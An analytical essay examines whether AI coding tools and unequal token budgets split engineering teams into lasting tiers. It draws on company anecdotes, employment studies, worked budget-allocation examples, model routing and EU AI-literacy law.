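Engineers on the same team produced very different amounts of work long before AI, and a wide spread of ability doesn't make a team two-tier. A two-tier team has to pass three tests:

1. There is a boundary. Most members clearly belong to one group or the other, or a rule separates them.
2. Few people cross it. Those who start in the lower group mostly stay there.
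3. It has consequences. Members of the lower group get worse work, ratings, pay or prospects as a result.

A team of ten fails the first test if one engineer merges 3 changes a month, the next merges 4, and so on up to 12, even though the highest figure is four times the lowest. The team might pass if five engineers each merged about four changes a month and the other five each merged about eleven.

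The second test needs records from more than one month, because a chart from the first month would look the same whether people leave the lower group quickly or slowly. If 10% of the lower group moves up every month and nobody falls back, 28% of its original members are still in it after a year, compared with 89% if only 1% moves up every month.

Two-tier wage systems pass all three tests by design. The employer pays everyone hired after a certain date on a lower scale than colleagues who do the same job, as the big American carmakers began to do after their 2007 union contracts. Workers can't change their hire date, so they stay on the lower scale until the employer and the union agree to a different arrangement.

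Technology firms have long had a similar divide between staff and contractors. In her Straits Times column *Meta is ushering in the era of the K-shaped company* (2026), Beth Kowitt describes contractors who lack the perks, job security and status of employees. She sees a new divide at Meta between top AI executives and researchers, some with nine-figure pay packages, and everyone else. The term "K-shaped" refers to the letter's two diverging strokes.

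Kowitt puts even employees who have adopted AI tools in the lower group, so a bigger token budget wouldn't move anyone into the upper one. The column relies on employees' complaints, pay figures and an account of layoffs. These are useful observations about morale at one troubled company, but Kowitt doesn't measure anyone's output or whether people move between the groups.

### How an early lead could grow

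The argument that AI creates lasting tiers depends on a feedback loop in which an engineer with a larger AI allowance produces more visible work, gets better assignments and ratings from the manager, and then receives an even larger allowance. Sharp similarly argues in LeadDev's *Your interview questions assume candidates can afford Claude Code Max* (2026) that people who can afford to experiment early learn to delegate better, which makes them easier to hire and gets them more access.

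A loop like this doesn't have to run away. Let k be the extra allowance, in per cent, that one turn of the loop brings for each 1% of advantage. For small advantages and k below 1:

final advantage = initial advantage ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, a 10% advantage grows by 5 percentage points, then 2.5, and so on, and levels off at 20%. If k is 1 or more, the advantage keeps growing.

The data from JetBrains suggest a small k. Engineers there who used twice as many tokens made about 8% more commits, so 1% more tokens went with about 0.11% more commits. If managers raised allowances in proportion to commits, k would be 0.11, and a 10% advantage would settle at about 11%. The loop would run away only if managers granted about 9% more tokens for every 1% more commits. This is only a correlation in one company over five weeks, and it doesn't account for what people learn from using the tools, which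 could strengthen the loop over a longer period.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed engineers for much longer. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit seats or tokens. The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

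A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising with accumulated use to about 1.5 times its earlier level. This supports the idea that the benefits of an early start compound, although developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. The company as a whole came close to its target after ten months.

The gains from AI were about the same at every level of seniority. But early adopters' output was nearly two standard deviations above that of other developers before they adopted AI. Someone who looked only at a chart from 2026 could easily credit AI with a lead that already existed.

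He and colleagues also found that the gains came mostly from newer code and were barely present in old systems. Assignments could therefore widen the gap even when nobody's allowance changes. If a manager gives the new project to the engineer with the most visible output and leaves a colleague with the old billing system, the first engineer will gain more from AI even though both have unlimited tokens.

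### When token use becomes the score

The loop is much stronger if managers reward token use directly, because engineers can then earn the reward without turning the tokens into useful work. Several technology companies did something like this in early 2026.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". According to Gergely Orosz, the tokens Meta's staff used in one month would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably paid far less. Engineers at Meta told him that people near the top produced throwaway work. Meta took the leaderboard down in April, soon after The Information reported on it.

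Microsoft's leaderboard showed how closely token use can follow seniority. Some of the company's most senior engineers were in the top five and vice-presidents were in the top twenty, although people in these roles had not usually written much code. A fairly new engineer at Microsoft told Orosz they inflated their token use for fear of seeming to use too little AI. They asked the AI questions already answered in the documentation and had it prototype features that nobody planned to release.

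Salesforce gave engineers a desktop widget that showed a minimum expected spend, recently $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. They could also look up any colleague's spending, and many worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. This gaming makes engineers look more alike. Two people with nearly equal token counts may work in completely different ways, so a company can't tell from those counts whether it has two tiers.

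In 2025, Shopify built the first such leaderboard that Orosz knows of, and later renamed it a usage dashboard to discourage competition. Its head of engineering asks the top spenders what they are building, which would make pointless spending embarrassing. In the New York Times column that The Star republished, the company said token use was only one of its measures of performance.

Performance reviews matter more than leaderboards because they can affect pay and promotion. Meta, Shopify and Orosz's financial technology firm already consider AI use in theirs. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools, according to He and colleagues. These employers meet the third test for people who choose not to use AI. They would also meet it for people who can't, such as engineers in an office that the vendor's contract doesn't cover, unless the reviewer allows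 for their lack of access.

Amit Koren, who leads AI product strategy at the property-services company JLL, told reporters that the company was considering how to avoid creating haves and have-nots. According to the article reporting his comments, JLL may change its appraisals so that they don't penalise staff who can't use AI tools. That would break the loop between output and ratings without using any more tokens. In the same article, Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, warns that people with better tools will produce better work and earn larger rewards, which their colleagues may resent.

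Ratings don't always favour heavy users, since the competence penalty can lower an AI user's standing among colleagues who don't use it.

There is much less evidence that good ratings lead to larger allowances, and it consists of anecdotes and one prediction. Cisco rewards its most valuable people with unlimited tokens, and a few companies set limits by seniority. Jenkins, a chief executive who builds agents as a sideline, told Fortune (2026) that many of his employees hit limits and have to ask for approval, while nobody limits him. One person quoted in the newsletter Every predicts that the biggest budgets will go to managers and to top engineers who can prove a return.

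Most engineers never reach their token cap, so even where a good rating brings more tokens, the increase often makes little difference. This last step of the loop matters mainly for the few heavy users who run short.

### Paying for tools to stay employable

An engineer with poor access can move to a better-equipped employer or buy a subscription. Either would count as movement between the groups, so the result of the second test depends partly on how easy each is.

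Hiring may be making the first route harder. James Lowman, an engineering team lead at the trade-infrastructure company Starboard, used to ask candidates about the last three Claude Code skills (reusable sets of instructions for the agent) they had written. A student applying for an internship answered "none" and said they couldn't afford anything beyond the free tools. Sharp told LeadDev that questions like this partly test who can pay to practise, and could turn a temporary shortage of resources into a permanent way of sorting people.

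Experienced engineers pay for AI tools too. James Rowe, an engineering manager who had recently been between jobs, spent $100 a month on agents and said every interviewer expected proficiency with them. Time may be harder to find than money. LeadDev retells a Washington Post story about a manager in San Francisco who asked his wife to take over nearly all of their daughter's care so he could spend nights and weekends becoming "AI native". He became one of the top AI users at his company, but a single parent with a full-time job couldn't have done the same.

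Meanwhile, students have lost some of their free access. In March 2026 GitHub removed the premium models from its Copilot plan for students, and in June it limited the plan to 200 credits a month. The announcement drew more than 6,700 downvotes, and one user complained that a single prompt had used up the month's credits.

Some candidates now negotiate token budgets in their job offers. One of Starboard's interns agreed to stay on part-time mainly to keep using the company's Claude plan. People that interested in a tool are likely to improve quickly once they get it, so screening them out for lack of practice may be a mistake. Starboard has replaced its take-home tests with a full day of work alongside the team, in which every candidate can use the same agents. Stack Overflow's director of platform engineering has considered buying candidates a month's subscription.

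All of this comes from interviews with a handful of people. Nobody has measured how many engineers pay for their own tools, or whether those who don't are less likely to get a job. A personal subscription can't fully replace access at work, because the engineer may not have permission to use it on the employer's code.

### Fewer jobs for juniors

The best-measured change affects people who never join the team. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or help with.

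Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations would also have reached 110% of its starting level, and 89 ÷ 110 is 0.81, so the shortfall is 19%. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. A year earlier the same measure gave 15%. (The first version of the paper reported 13%, but from a different calculation.)

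The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs didn't become more likely to leave or lose them, and base pay hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The most serious objection concerns education. In companies with records since 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces that difference to 9 points, which could plausibly be due to chance. But AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case this adjustment would remove some of AI's effect.

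Critics have also blamed higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The August data support them. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the gap at 18 points, and the shortfall kept growing long after rates had peaked.

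A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that employment of young software developers declined while that of older developers held steady or grew. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, find that the total number of coders in the United States is still growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT, and that slowdowns in the industries that employ them don't explain the change. According to The Decoder, the gap between actual and expected employment opened only in mid-2024 and is widest at firms that build software on contract. Coding agents can't have started this gap because they arrived in 2025.

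*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) looks at firms instead of occupations. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm has advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. In the May 2026 version, 10,433 of about 281,000 American firms qualify. Junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. The trend in senior employment didn't change.

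Slower hiring was again the main cause. The decline began so soon after ChatGPT's release that firms may have been acting on what they expected AI to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that if those expectations were too high, the decline could be temporary.

In their model, juniors can gain the most from a tool and still lose jobs. AI makes juniors more productive at the tasks they keep but takes over some of their other tasks entirely, so a firm may need fewer juniors for the work that remains.

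A team's average output can rise because juniors leave, which is a different effect from unequal tools. If six engineers each merge ten changes a month and four juniors each merge five, the average is eight. When two of the juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to 8.75, even though nobody's access, skill or output has changed and the two remaining juniors are no further behind. Giving those two more tokens wouldn't help the people the company didn't hire.

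The juniors who do have jobs don't seem to be short of AI. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that early-career workers at companies paying for ChatGPT Enterprise used it especially intensively. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors at adopting firms were slightly more likely to be promoted than before, the opposite of what we would expect if they were stuck in a lower tier. Both results cover many occupations and provide little evidence about coding agents in particular.

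At the extreme, AI can shrink a team to one person, leaving no tiers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the Brazilian bank Itaú that managers had planned for four people over six three-week sprints. One experienced engineer with four AI agents finished it in three sprints, using 3 person-sprints instead of the planned 24, or 87.5% less. This result comes from a single project, and the engineer also collected the data for the study. The engineer had worked with the bank's systems for four years, and the researchers think this knowledge was essential, so a junior engineer with the same agents could hardly have done the job.

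### Reasons the groups may not last

Employers have changed their rules too quickly for most allowances to create permanent groups. Within months, Meta went from ranking its heaviest users to limiting their spending. Amazon also dropped its leaderboard after employees gamed it, according to The Next Web. Salesforce had monthly limits of $250 for Claude Code and $170 for Cursor, which engineers could exceed by pressing a button. It then removed the limits for some departments.

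But a company can change the amounts without changing whom it favours. If it halves every limit, a senior engineer with four times a junior's allowance still has four times as much. Rules based on seniority or department are therefore more likely to create lasting groups than a low cap for everyone.

Cheaper models should help people with small budgets. Companies are moving simple tasks to cheaper or open-source models, and The Next Web describes software that automatically chooses a suitable model for each task. The finance company's head of AI told Orosz that Opus was only a few per cent more intelligent than Sonnet, yet used up engineers' budgets almost immediately. If the difference is that small, an engineer restricted to Sonnet isn't missing much.

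But the best models also keep improving. In METR's pilot experiment, people with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, which was one of the strongest models at the start of the year. An engineer whose employer always allows last year's best model will stay a year behind, even though their tool improves every few months.

New tools can also make old skills obsolete. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the records of Cursor use run from February 2025 until the company dropped Cursor a year later. By then most engineers were using Claude Code. Anyone who had spent months mastering Cursor's features had to start again with everyone else.

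Some of what developers had learned must have carried over, though, because their gains kept growing with accumulated use across both tools. He and colleagues also found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases. This conflicts with Demirer and colleagues' finding that early adopters of Claude Code gained mostly when better models arrived. But the company's records don't include which model each developer used, so a real jump could have been spread over several months and hard to detect. Until someone resolves this conflict, teams can't safely assume that late starters can catch up just by waiting for the next model.

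A team that speeds up code review removes one of the expected limits on how far its fastest engineers can get ahead, as this company did. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the lighter checking did no visible harm during the study.

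Faster coding can also shift the bottleneck to product planning and design. At a healthcare company in Orosz's interviews, engineers now finish work so quickly that they have to wait for product managers and designers, and the most senior engineers have started writing the product plans themselves. Juniors are less likely to get that chance, so senior engineers may gain influence over what the company builds even if AI speeds up everyone's coding equally.

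### Studies that follow individuals

No published study seems to have followed the same team through the whole loop, in which token allowances affect output, output affects ratings, and ratings affect the next allowance. He et al. come closest, with 28 months of data on one company, but they compare developers with their own past and report results by seniority and type of code, not by team. The company also had no token limits, so the study can't show what happens when some developers get more tokens than others.

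*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two years of detailed records from the code editors of 800 developers. AI users wrote substantially more code than non-users and also deleted more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) found that professional engineers came to see their work as involving modestly more code checking during the study. Neither study tracked assignments, pay or promotion.

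The existing records offer some evidence on the first test. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written went from almost none to about 90%, so by April 2026 little boundary remained between engineers who used AI and engineers who didn't. But of the 564 developers with enough data, 113 never adopted either tool. This one in five may not be a lower tier, because the count goes back to January 2024, more than a year before the first usage records, and some of those developers may have left before they had a tool to adopt.

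## How a limited AI budget could be divided

When engineers want to use more AI than their employer will pay for, somebody has to decide who gets it. Companies have tried or discussed five rules:

1. Everyone gets the same allowance.
2. The people who get the most from AI receive more.
3. Everyone gets a basic allowance, with top-ups for projects that need them.
4. Software chooses a model for each task, so the money follows the work and not the person.
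5. Nobody has a cap.

Most engineers never reach their usage limits, so how the budget is divided matters mainly to heavy users. It can also matter to beginners if the basic allowance is too small to learn with.

### Where the last dollar should go

In economic theory, a company that only wants to maximize output should keep moving money to whoever would add the most output with the next dollar, until the last dollar adds the same amount for everyone.

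Suppose Ana turns x dollars of tokens into 2√x units of useful work, and Ben turns them into √x. Returns diminish for both, so either engineer needs four times the money to double their output. The next dollar adds about 1/√x units for Ana and 1/(2√x) for Ben. Total output is highest when these amounts are equal, which happens when Ana has four times as much money as Ben. With $1,000 to divide, Ana would get $800 and Ben $200.

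| Ana's and Ben's budgets | Ana's output | Ben's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 and $500 | 44.7 | 22.4 | 67.1 |
| $800 and $200 | 56.6 | 14.1 | 70.7 |
| $200 and $800 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 56.6 |

The efficient split raises total output by 5% compared with equal budgets, but it also raises Ana's output from twice Ben's to four times. If the company mistakes Ben for the better user, it loses 16%. Let p be the chance that it picks the right person. The 800/200 split beats equality on average only if:

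70.7 × p + 56.6 × (1 − p) > 67.1

This requires p to be above about 0.74. A company that is only 74% sure could choose a milder split. The best one gives about $656 to the engineer it believes is better, but the expected output is then 67.9, only 1% more than with equal budgets.

The answer changes if returns diminish more slowly. A square root is an exponent of 0.5, and the closer the exponent is to 1, the more slowly the return on extra money falls.

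| Exponent | Efficient split | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | $685 and $315 | 0.7% | 2% | 75% |
| 0.5 | $800 and $200 | 5% | 16% | 74% |
| 0.8 | $970 and $30 | 17% | 36% | 68% |
| 1 | $1,000 and nothing | 33% | 33% | 50% |

The 0.11 comes from JetBrains, where engineers who used 1% more tokens made about 0.11% more commits. If the true exponent were that low, dividing the budget perfectly would raise the company's output by less than 1%, and halving both allowances would lower it by only 7%. The true exponent may be higher, because the 0.11 is a correlation and commits leave out much of what people use agents for. Still, the case for very unequal budgets depends on one of the lower rows of the table being right.

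### The same for everyone

Equal allowances make sense if engineers get similar returns, or if the company can't tell whose returns are higher. They are also predictable, leave little room for favouritism and give everyone a chance to practise. The aerospace manufacturer with the $250 cap uses equal allowances.

Neely (2026), in *Govern AI value, not the token allowance*, objects that giving everyone the same allowance underfunds people who have learned to use the tool well and overfunds those who haven't. The first point is right, but the second matters less where the company pays by the token, because unused allowance costs it nothing.

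Databricks, the data and AI company, found a more practical problem. Agrawal, Cao and colleagues, in *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*, describe how it once gave every engineer the same default monthly limit. Between 500 and 1,000 engineers hit it each month and had to request more, sometimes several times. Every increase was permanent, so someone who had made one expensive mistake kept the larger limit indefinitely. (In June an engineering leader at Databricks had said its engineers had no limit, perhaps because they could always ask for more.)

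### More for the people who get the most from it

Mike Taylor, head of tech consulting at Every, expects companies to run token budgets like trading portfolios. A bank lets a good trader manage many times their salary, and Taylor thinks capable engineers will likewise get several times their salary to spend on tokens. They would face risk limits and audits and need approval for large bets. In the newsletter's example, an intern gets a cheap model, most employees get something like Codex, and only top engineers get the most powerful models.

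Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, plans to limit heavy spending to its most efficient engineers, according to The Information. The software company 8x8 has discussed basing access on need instead, by requiring employees to prove that an older model can't do a job before they get the newest one.

The rule assumes that returns differ a lot between people, that the differences last, and that the company can measure them. Measuring them is easier in trading than in software, because a bank can see each day how much money a trader has made or lost, while a software company may wait months to learn whether a feature earned anything.

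Neely wants companies to ask what each dollar produces, which is a better question than how much each person may spend. To divide a budget, though, they need to know what the next dollar would produce, and past spending can mislead them. If an engineer's first $100 saves two days of work and the next $100 pays for an agent to reread the same files, the average return looks excellent even though the second $100 produced nothing. Returns are hardest to measure for people who haven't had access, because they have no record to judge and their first weeks with an agent may reveal little about how well they will use it later.

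Finding out which engineers gain most from AI takes a long time because output varies so much from week to week. Suppose AI raises one engineer's output by 30% more than another's, and weekly output varies as much as it did at JetBrains, where half or double the usual amount was normal. If those variations are independent from week to week, a company would need about three months of data without AI and three months with it to have a 75% chance of correctly identifying who gains more. By then there would be a new model, and a different engineer might gain more from it.

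Rewarding past use, a shortcut that will tempt many companies, can encourage employees to send queries they don't need. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this. A Chinese medical-device company required about 5,000 employees, including salespeople, researchers and administrators, to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant, and fined those who repeatedly fell short. The rule got many people to try the assistant, but 12% of those who used it sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220, and 31% of the queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work.

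The company later halved the target, and its branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them. Employees with the lower target sent 29 fewer queries a month, or 30% fewer, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. The number of useful queries hardly changed, and salespeople sold 7% more. The branches weren't chosen at random, but sales in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change.

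This was a minimum backed by fines, not a budget. But an employer that bases next month's budget on this month's use creates a similar incentive, because an engineer with $300 left on the 28th has a reason to use it up.

### A common base with top-ups

After its trouble with a single limit, Databricks separated accidents from expensive projects. Agrawal and colleagues give the rule for how far an engineer can spend at any moment:

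limit = the smaller of (spending so far this month + one increment) and (monthly maximum)

Suppose the increment is $200, the monthly maximum is $2,000, and an engineer starts the day having spent $600. At $800 the agents stop until the engineer presses a button to confirm that the spending is intentional, which a runaway script can't do. At $2,000 the engineer has to ask a manager for a higher maximum. The manager can approve two or five times that amount, or an effectively unlimited budget, but only for the length of the project, typically one, three or six months. Then the maximum goes back to $2,000.

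The time limit matters for the argument about split teams because it keeps a privilege granted for one large project from becoming permanent. The rule is also easier for managers to apply, since they need to judge whether a project justifies the money, not which engineer uses AI tools better.

Other versions are less generous or longer-lasting. Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026) reports that the company's monthly "AI wallets" for research and development staff vary by role, and that employees can ask for more when theirs run out. Accenture pays for a small base allowance centrally and charges the rest to projects. Waterschoot says that a base allowance for everyone plus a project code is close to what he would recommend. His main objection is that Accenture adopted it only after encouraging people to use as much AI as they could.

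A base can be too small to be useful, though. Accenture's $29 would cover about two days of average Claude Code use. Top-ups also favour people on prominent projects, who may get extra tokens repeatedly even if each top-up expires on time.

### Letting software choose the model

A model router is a program that sends each task to a suitable model, usually a cheap one for easy work and an expensive one for hard work. Routing saves money only if many tasks don't need the best model. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) assembled about 10,000 coding tasks and found that the best of eight models varied with the type of task. Running Claude Opus 4.6 on the tasks cost about 12 times as much as running the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5.

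*Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, by Mathur, Zhou and colleagues, describes a router that Databricks tested on its own engineers' work. A small, fast model reads the task description and labels the task by features such as how localised the fix looks. The router starts from a medium-sized model and moves to a larger or smaller one depending on the labels. It keeps the same model for the whole session, because switching would discard the cached text that makes agents affordable. On the company's internal tasks, the router did better than any single model, at 65% of the cost per task of a leading model such as Opus 5.

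A saving of that size would let an engineer with a $250 cap, whose tasks cost $6 each, run 64 tasks instead of 41. But Databricks sells this router, and its benchmark tasks had clear descriptions. Real sessions often begin with a vague symptom and then move to another subject.

There is a cruder method that doesn't need to predict difficulty. A cascade tries a small model first and starts again with a large one if the small model fails or takes too long:

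average cost = small model's cost + (share of tasks passed on × large model's cost)

Suppose every task goes first to a small model that costs $1 per task, and half are then passed to a large model that costs $5. The average cost is $3.50 per task, compared with $5 for using the large model alone. This cascade saves money as long as it passes on fewer than 80% of tasks.

Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, used recorded runs on 466 real software issues to simulate a cascade in which a small model tries each issue first and a large model starts over if the small one runs out of time. The cascade solved as many issues as the large model alone and used 16.4% less computing. A router given human difficulty ratings in advance would have saved 17.9%. The simulation allowed each model only one attempt at each issue. Because starting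 over takes extra time, the cascade suits agents that work unattended. In practice, someone also has to notice when the small model finishes in time with a wrong answer.

Cheap models can also waste money. In Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026), Tomás Hernando Kofman, whose company Not Diamond sells model routing, said that a badly chosen small model may take longer to do the same work.

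In principle, routing ignores who is asking, so a junior engineer with a hard problem would get the same model as a principal engineer. But a router that reads the opening prompt may misclassify a beginner's vague description of a hard problem as an easy task, and assign a weak model to the person least able to spot its errors. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

### No cap, and the demand for results

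The case for removing caps is that tokens cost little compared with an engineer's time. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, $2,000 of tokens a month pays for itself by saving 20 hours. In the Fortune article *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen and Mohen (2026) argue that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. Three of their colleagues who had never built a website made one in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens, after an agency had quoted $60,000.

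That example leaves out nine days of staff time, though counting them would hardly have closed the gap. The bigger weakness is that two enthusiasts chose their best stories. A large return on the first few hundred dollars also doesn't show what the fifth thousand dollars spent on an engineer would return.

SemiAnalysis doesn't cap its staff's AI use, because its top performers use the most tokens. A handful of employees spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day, while others spend almost nothing, according to Huang and colleagues. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sets no limit on AI use at work, 凤凰网 reported in September. The founder of an infrastructure company with about 700 people told Orosz that most staff limit their own use.

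Some writers doubt that developers will limit their own AI spending. In *An Unlimited Token Budget*, the database blogger way0utwest (2026) compares uncapped tokens with uncapped cloud computing, where developers who keep changing their code can trigger unbudgeted builds. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for this doubt. Unless AI is free, workers prefer to take on more projects and put less effort into each than the firm wants, leaving the firm with the AI bill.

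Unlimited tokens could even lower output. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, models a team of fixed size in which each engineer uses T million tokens a month:

output is proportional to T^β × e^(−λT)

Here β measures how much tokens help, and λ measures how quickly checking the AI's work overloads people. Output peaks at T = β ÷ λ. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.4 and 0.008, the peak is 50 million tokens, or about 50 sessions like the sample one in Anthropic's guide. At 100 million, output would be 12% lower than at the peak. These values aren't estimates from data, so the model shows only that a peak could exist, beyond which more tokens would reduce output even if they were free.

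Finance departments tend to start by asking what the company has gained from AI so far. Uber's chief operating officer said spending was getting "harder to justify" because the company couldn't link higher token use to better features for customers, according to IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?*. In a leaked June meeting that Waterschoot quotes, an Accenture strategist said senior executives were still asking whether they were getting value for money.

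George Sivulka, who runs the AI company Hebbia, estimates that one employee in a hundred knows how to give AI the context it needs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'You just hired a million bad employees'*). This is a guess, and he sells software to companies with this problem. The same article mentions an executive whose company's monthly bill had grown from about $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, and who had no plans to cut back.

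Neither finance nor engineering can easily set the total budget alone. In *Who sets the AI budget?*, Morley (2026) argues that engineers won't ask for a tenfold increase even if the company's plans need one, and that finance can't tell waste from useful work by looking at the bill. Checking the largest accounts may help more than capping everyone. Cohen reports that Accenture found fewer than 10% of users and workflows caused most of the cost in nearly every deployment it examined.

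### What anyone has tested

No published study seems to have compared two of these rules among engineers and measured what the teams produced.

| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Equal allowances | Companies' descriptions, including the flood of requests at Databricks |
| More for the highest returns | Proposals and plans. Gong and colleagues tested the related practice of rewarding use |
| Base with top-ups | Databricks' description, with expected results but no measured change in output |
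| Automatic choice of model | Tests of cost and success on coding tasks, but not of its effect on gaps between engineers |
| No cap | He and colleagues' study of one company without limits, with no capped company for comparison |

Companies' own pilots tend not to show whether a budget rule improves work. According to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026), Salesforce has set monthly budgets by role for sales, customer-success and services staff, and a pilot team stayed under budget. This suggests only that the budget was large enough for that team. A large employer could learn more by randomly assigning different budget rules to whole teams for a few months, then comparing released work, time spent on review and the gap between colleagues.

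### Fair chances and fair ratings

A division that maximises output can still be unfair. Ben gets $200 in the example because he uses tokens less well today, but that may be because he has had less practice. If six months on $500 would make him as good as Ana, the two would then produce 89.4 units a month, compared with 70.7 under the efficient split. The company would produce 3.6 fewer units a month while he learned, then make up the loss in little more than a month. Practice may not help anyone that much, but a company that divides the budget only by current returns will never find out. A beginner therefore benefits more from a base budget large enough for real work than from a promise of extra money for those who have already proved themselves.

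An unequal split also makes it harder to rate engineers fairly. Ana would produce twice as much as Ben with the same budget. With $800 for Ana and $200 for Ben, she produces four times as much, so a manager who compares their output will overrate her. A manager who divides output by spending will get 0.071 units per dollar for both and conclude that they are equally good. A fair reviewer has to consider what each person could reasonably have done with the tools they had, which a dashboard doesn't measure.

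Some allocation rules could also break discrimination law. In the EU and Britain, a rule that looks neutral can be indirect discrimination if it puts one sex or age group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. At the Chinese company that Gai, Hou and Tu studied, setting budgets in proportion to past prompts would have given the median female user of the assistant 32% less than the median male user. Saving money alone is generally not a sufficient defence, so an employer would probably need evidence that past use predicts good use. The loose link between tokens and commits at JetBrains wouldn't support that claim.

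The clearest danger of basing AI budgets on monthly usage totals is that it could penalize employees who take leave. Someone who returned after four months away would start with the smallest allowance on the team. Twenty-six Meta employees allege a similar problem in a lawsuit over the company's layoffs in May, according to 虎嗅网's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026). They allege that Meta took AI activity and token use into account and kept counting during sick leave and maternity leave, which lowered their scores.

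### The EU's duty on AI literacy

The EU's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 made this duty milder but kept it mandatory, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. Article 4 now requires these organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, so an employer must make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a set result.

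The AI literacy duty covers companies of any size that use AI, and extends to contractors who use it on their behalf. According to *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, employers can choose their own form of training and don't need certificates. The regulator advises them to keep records, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

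An employer that gives juniors a coding agent but trains only its senior engineers could therefore have trouble showing that it complied with the Act. The Act defines literacy as the ability to use AI in an informed way and to understand its opportunities and risks, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a token budget, a strong model or lessons in working faster. The German guide describes the duty as covering people who operate or use AI for the organisation, so an engineer with no access at all may not be covered.
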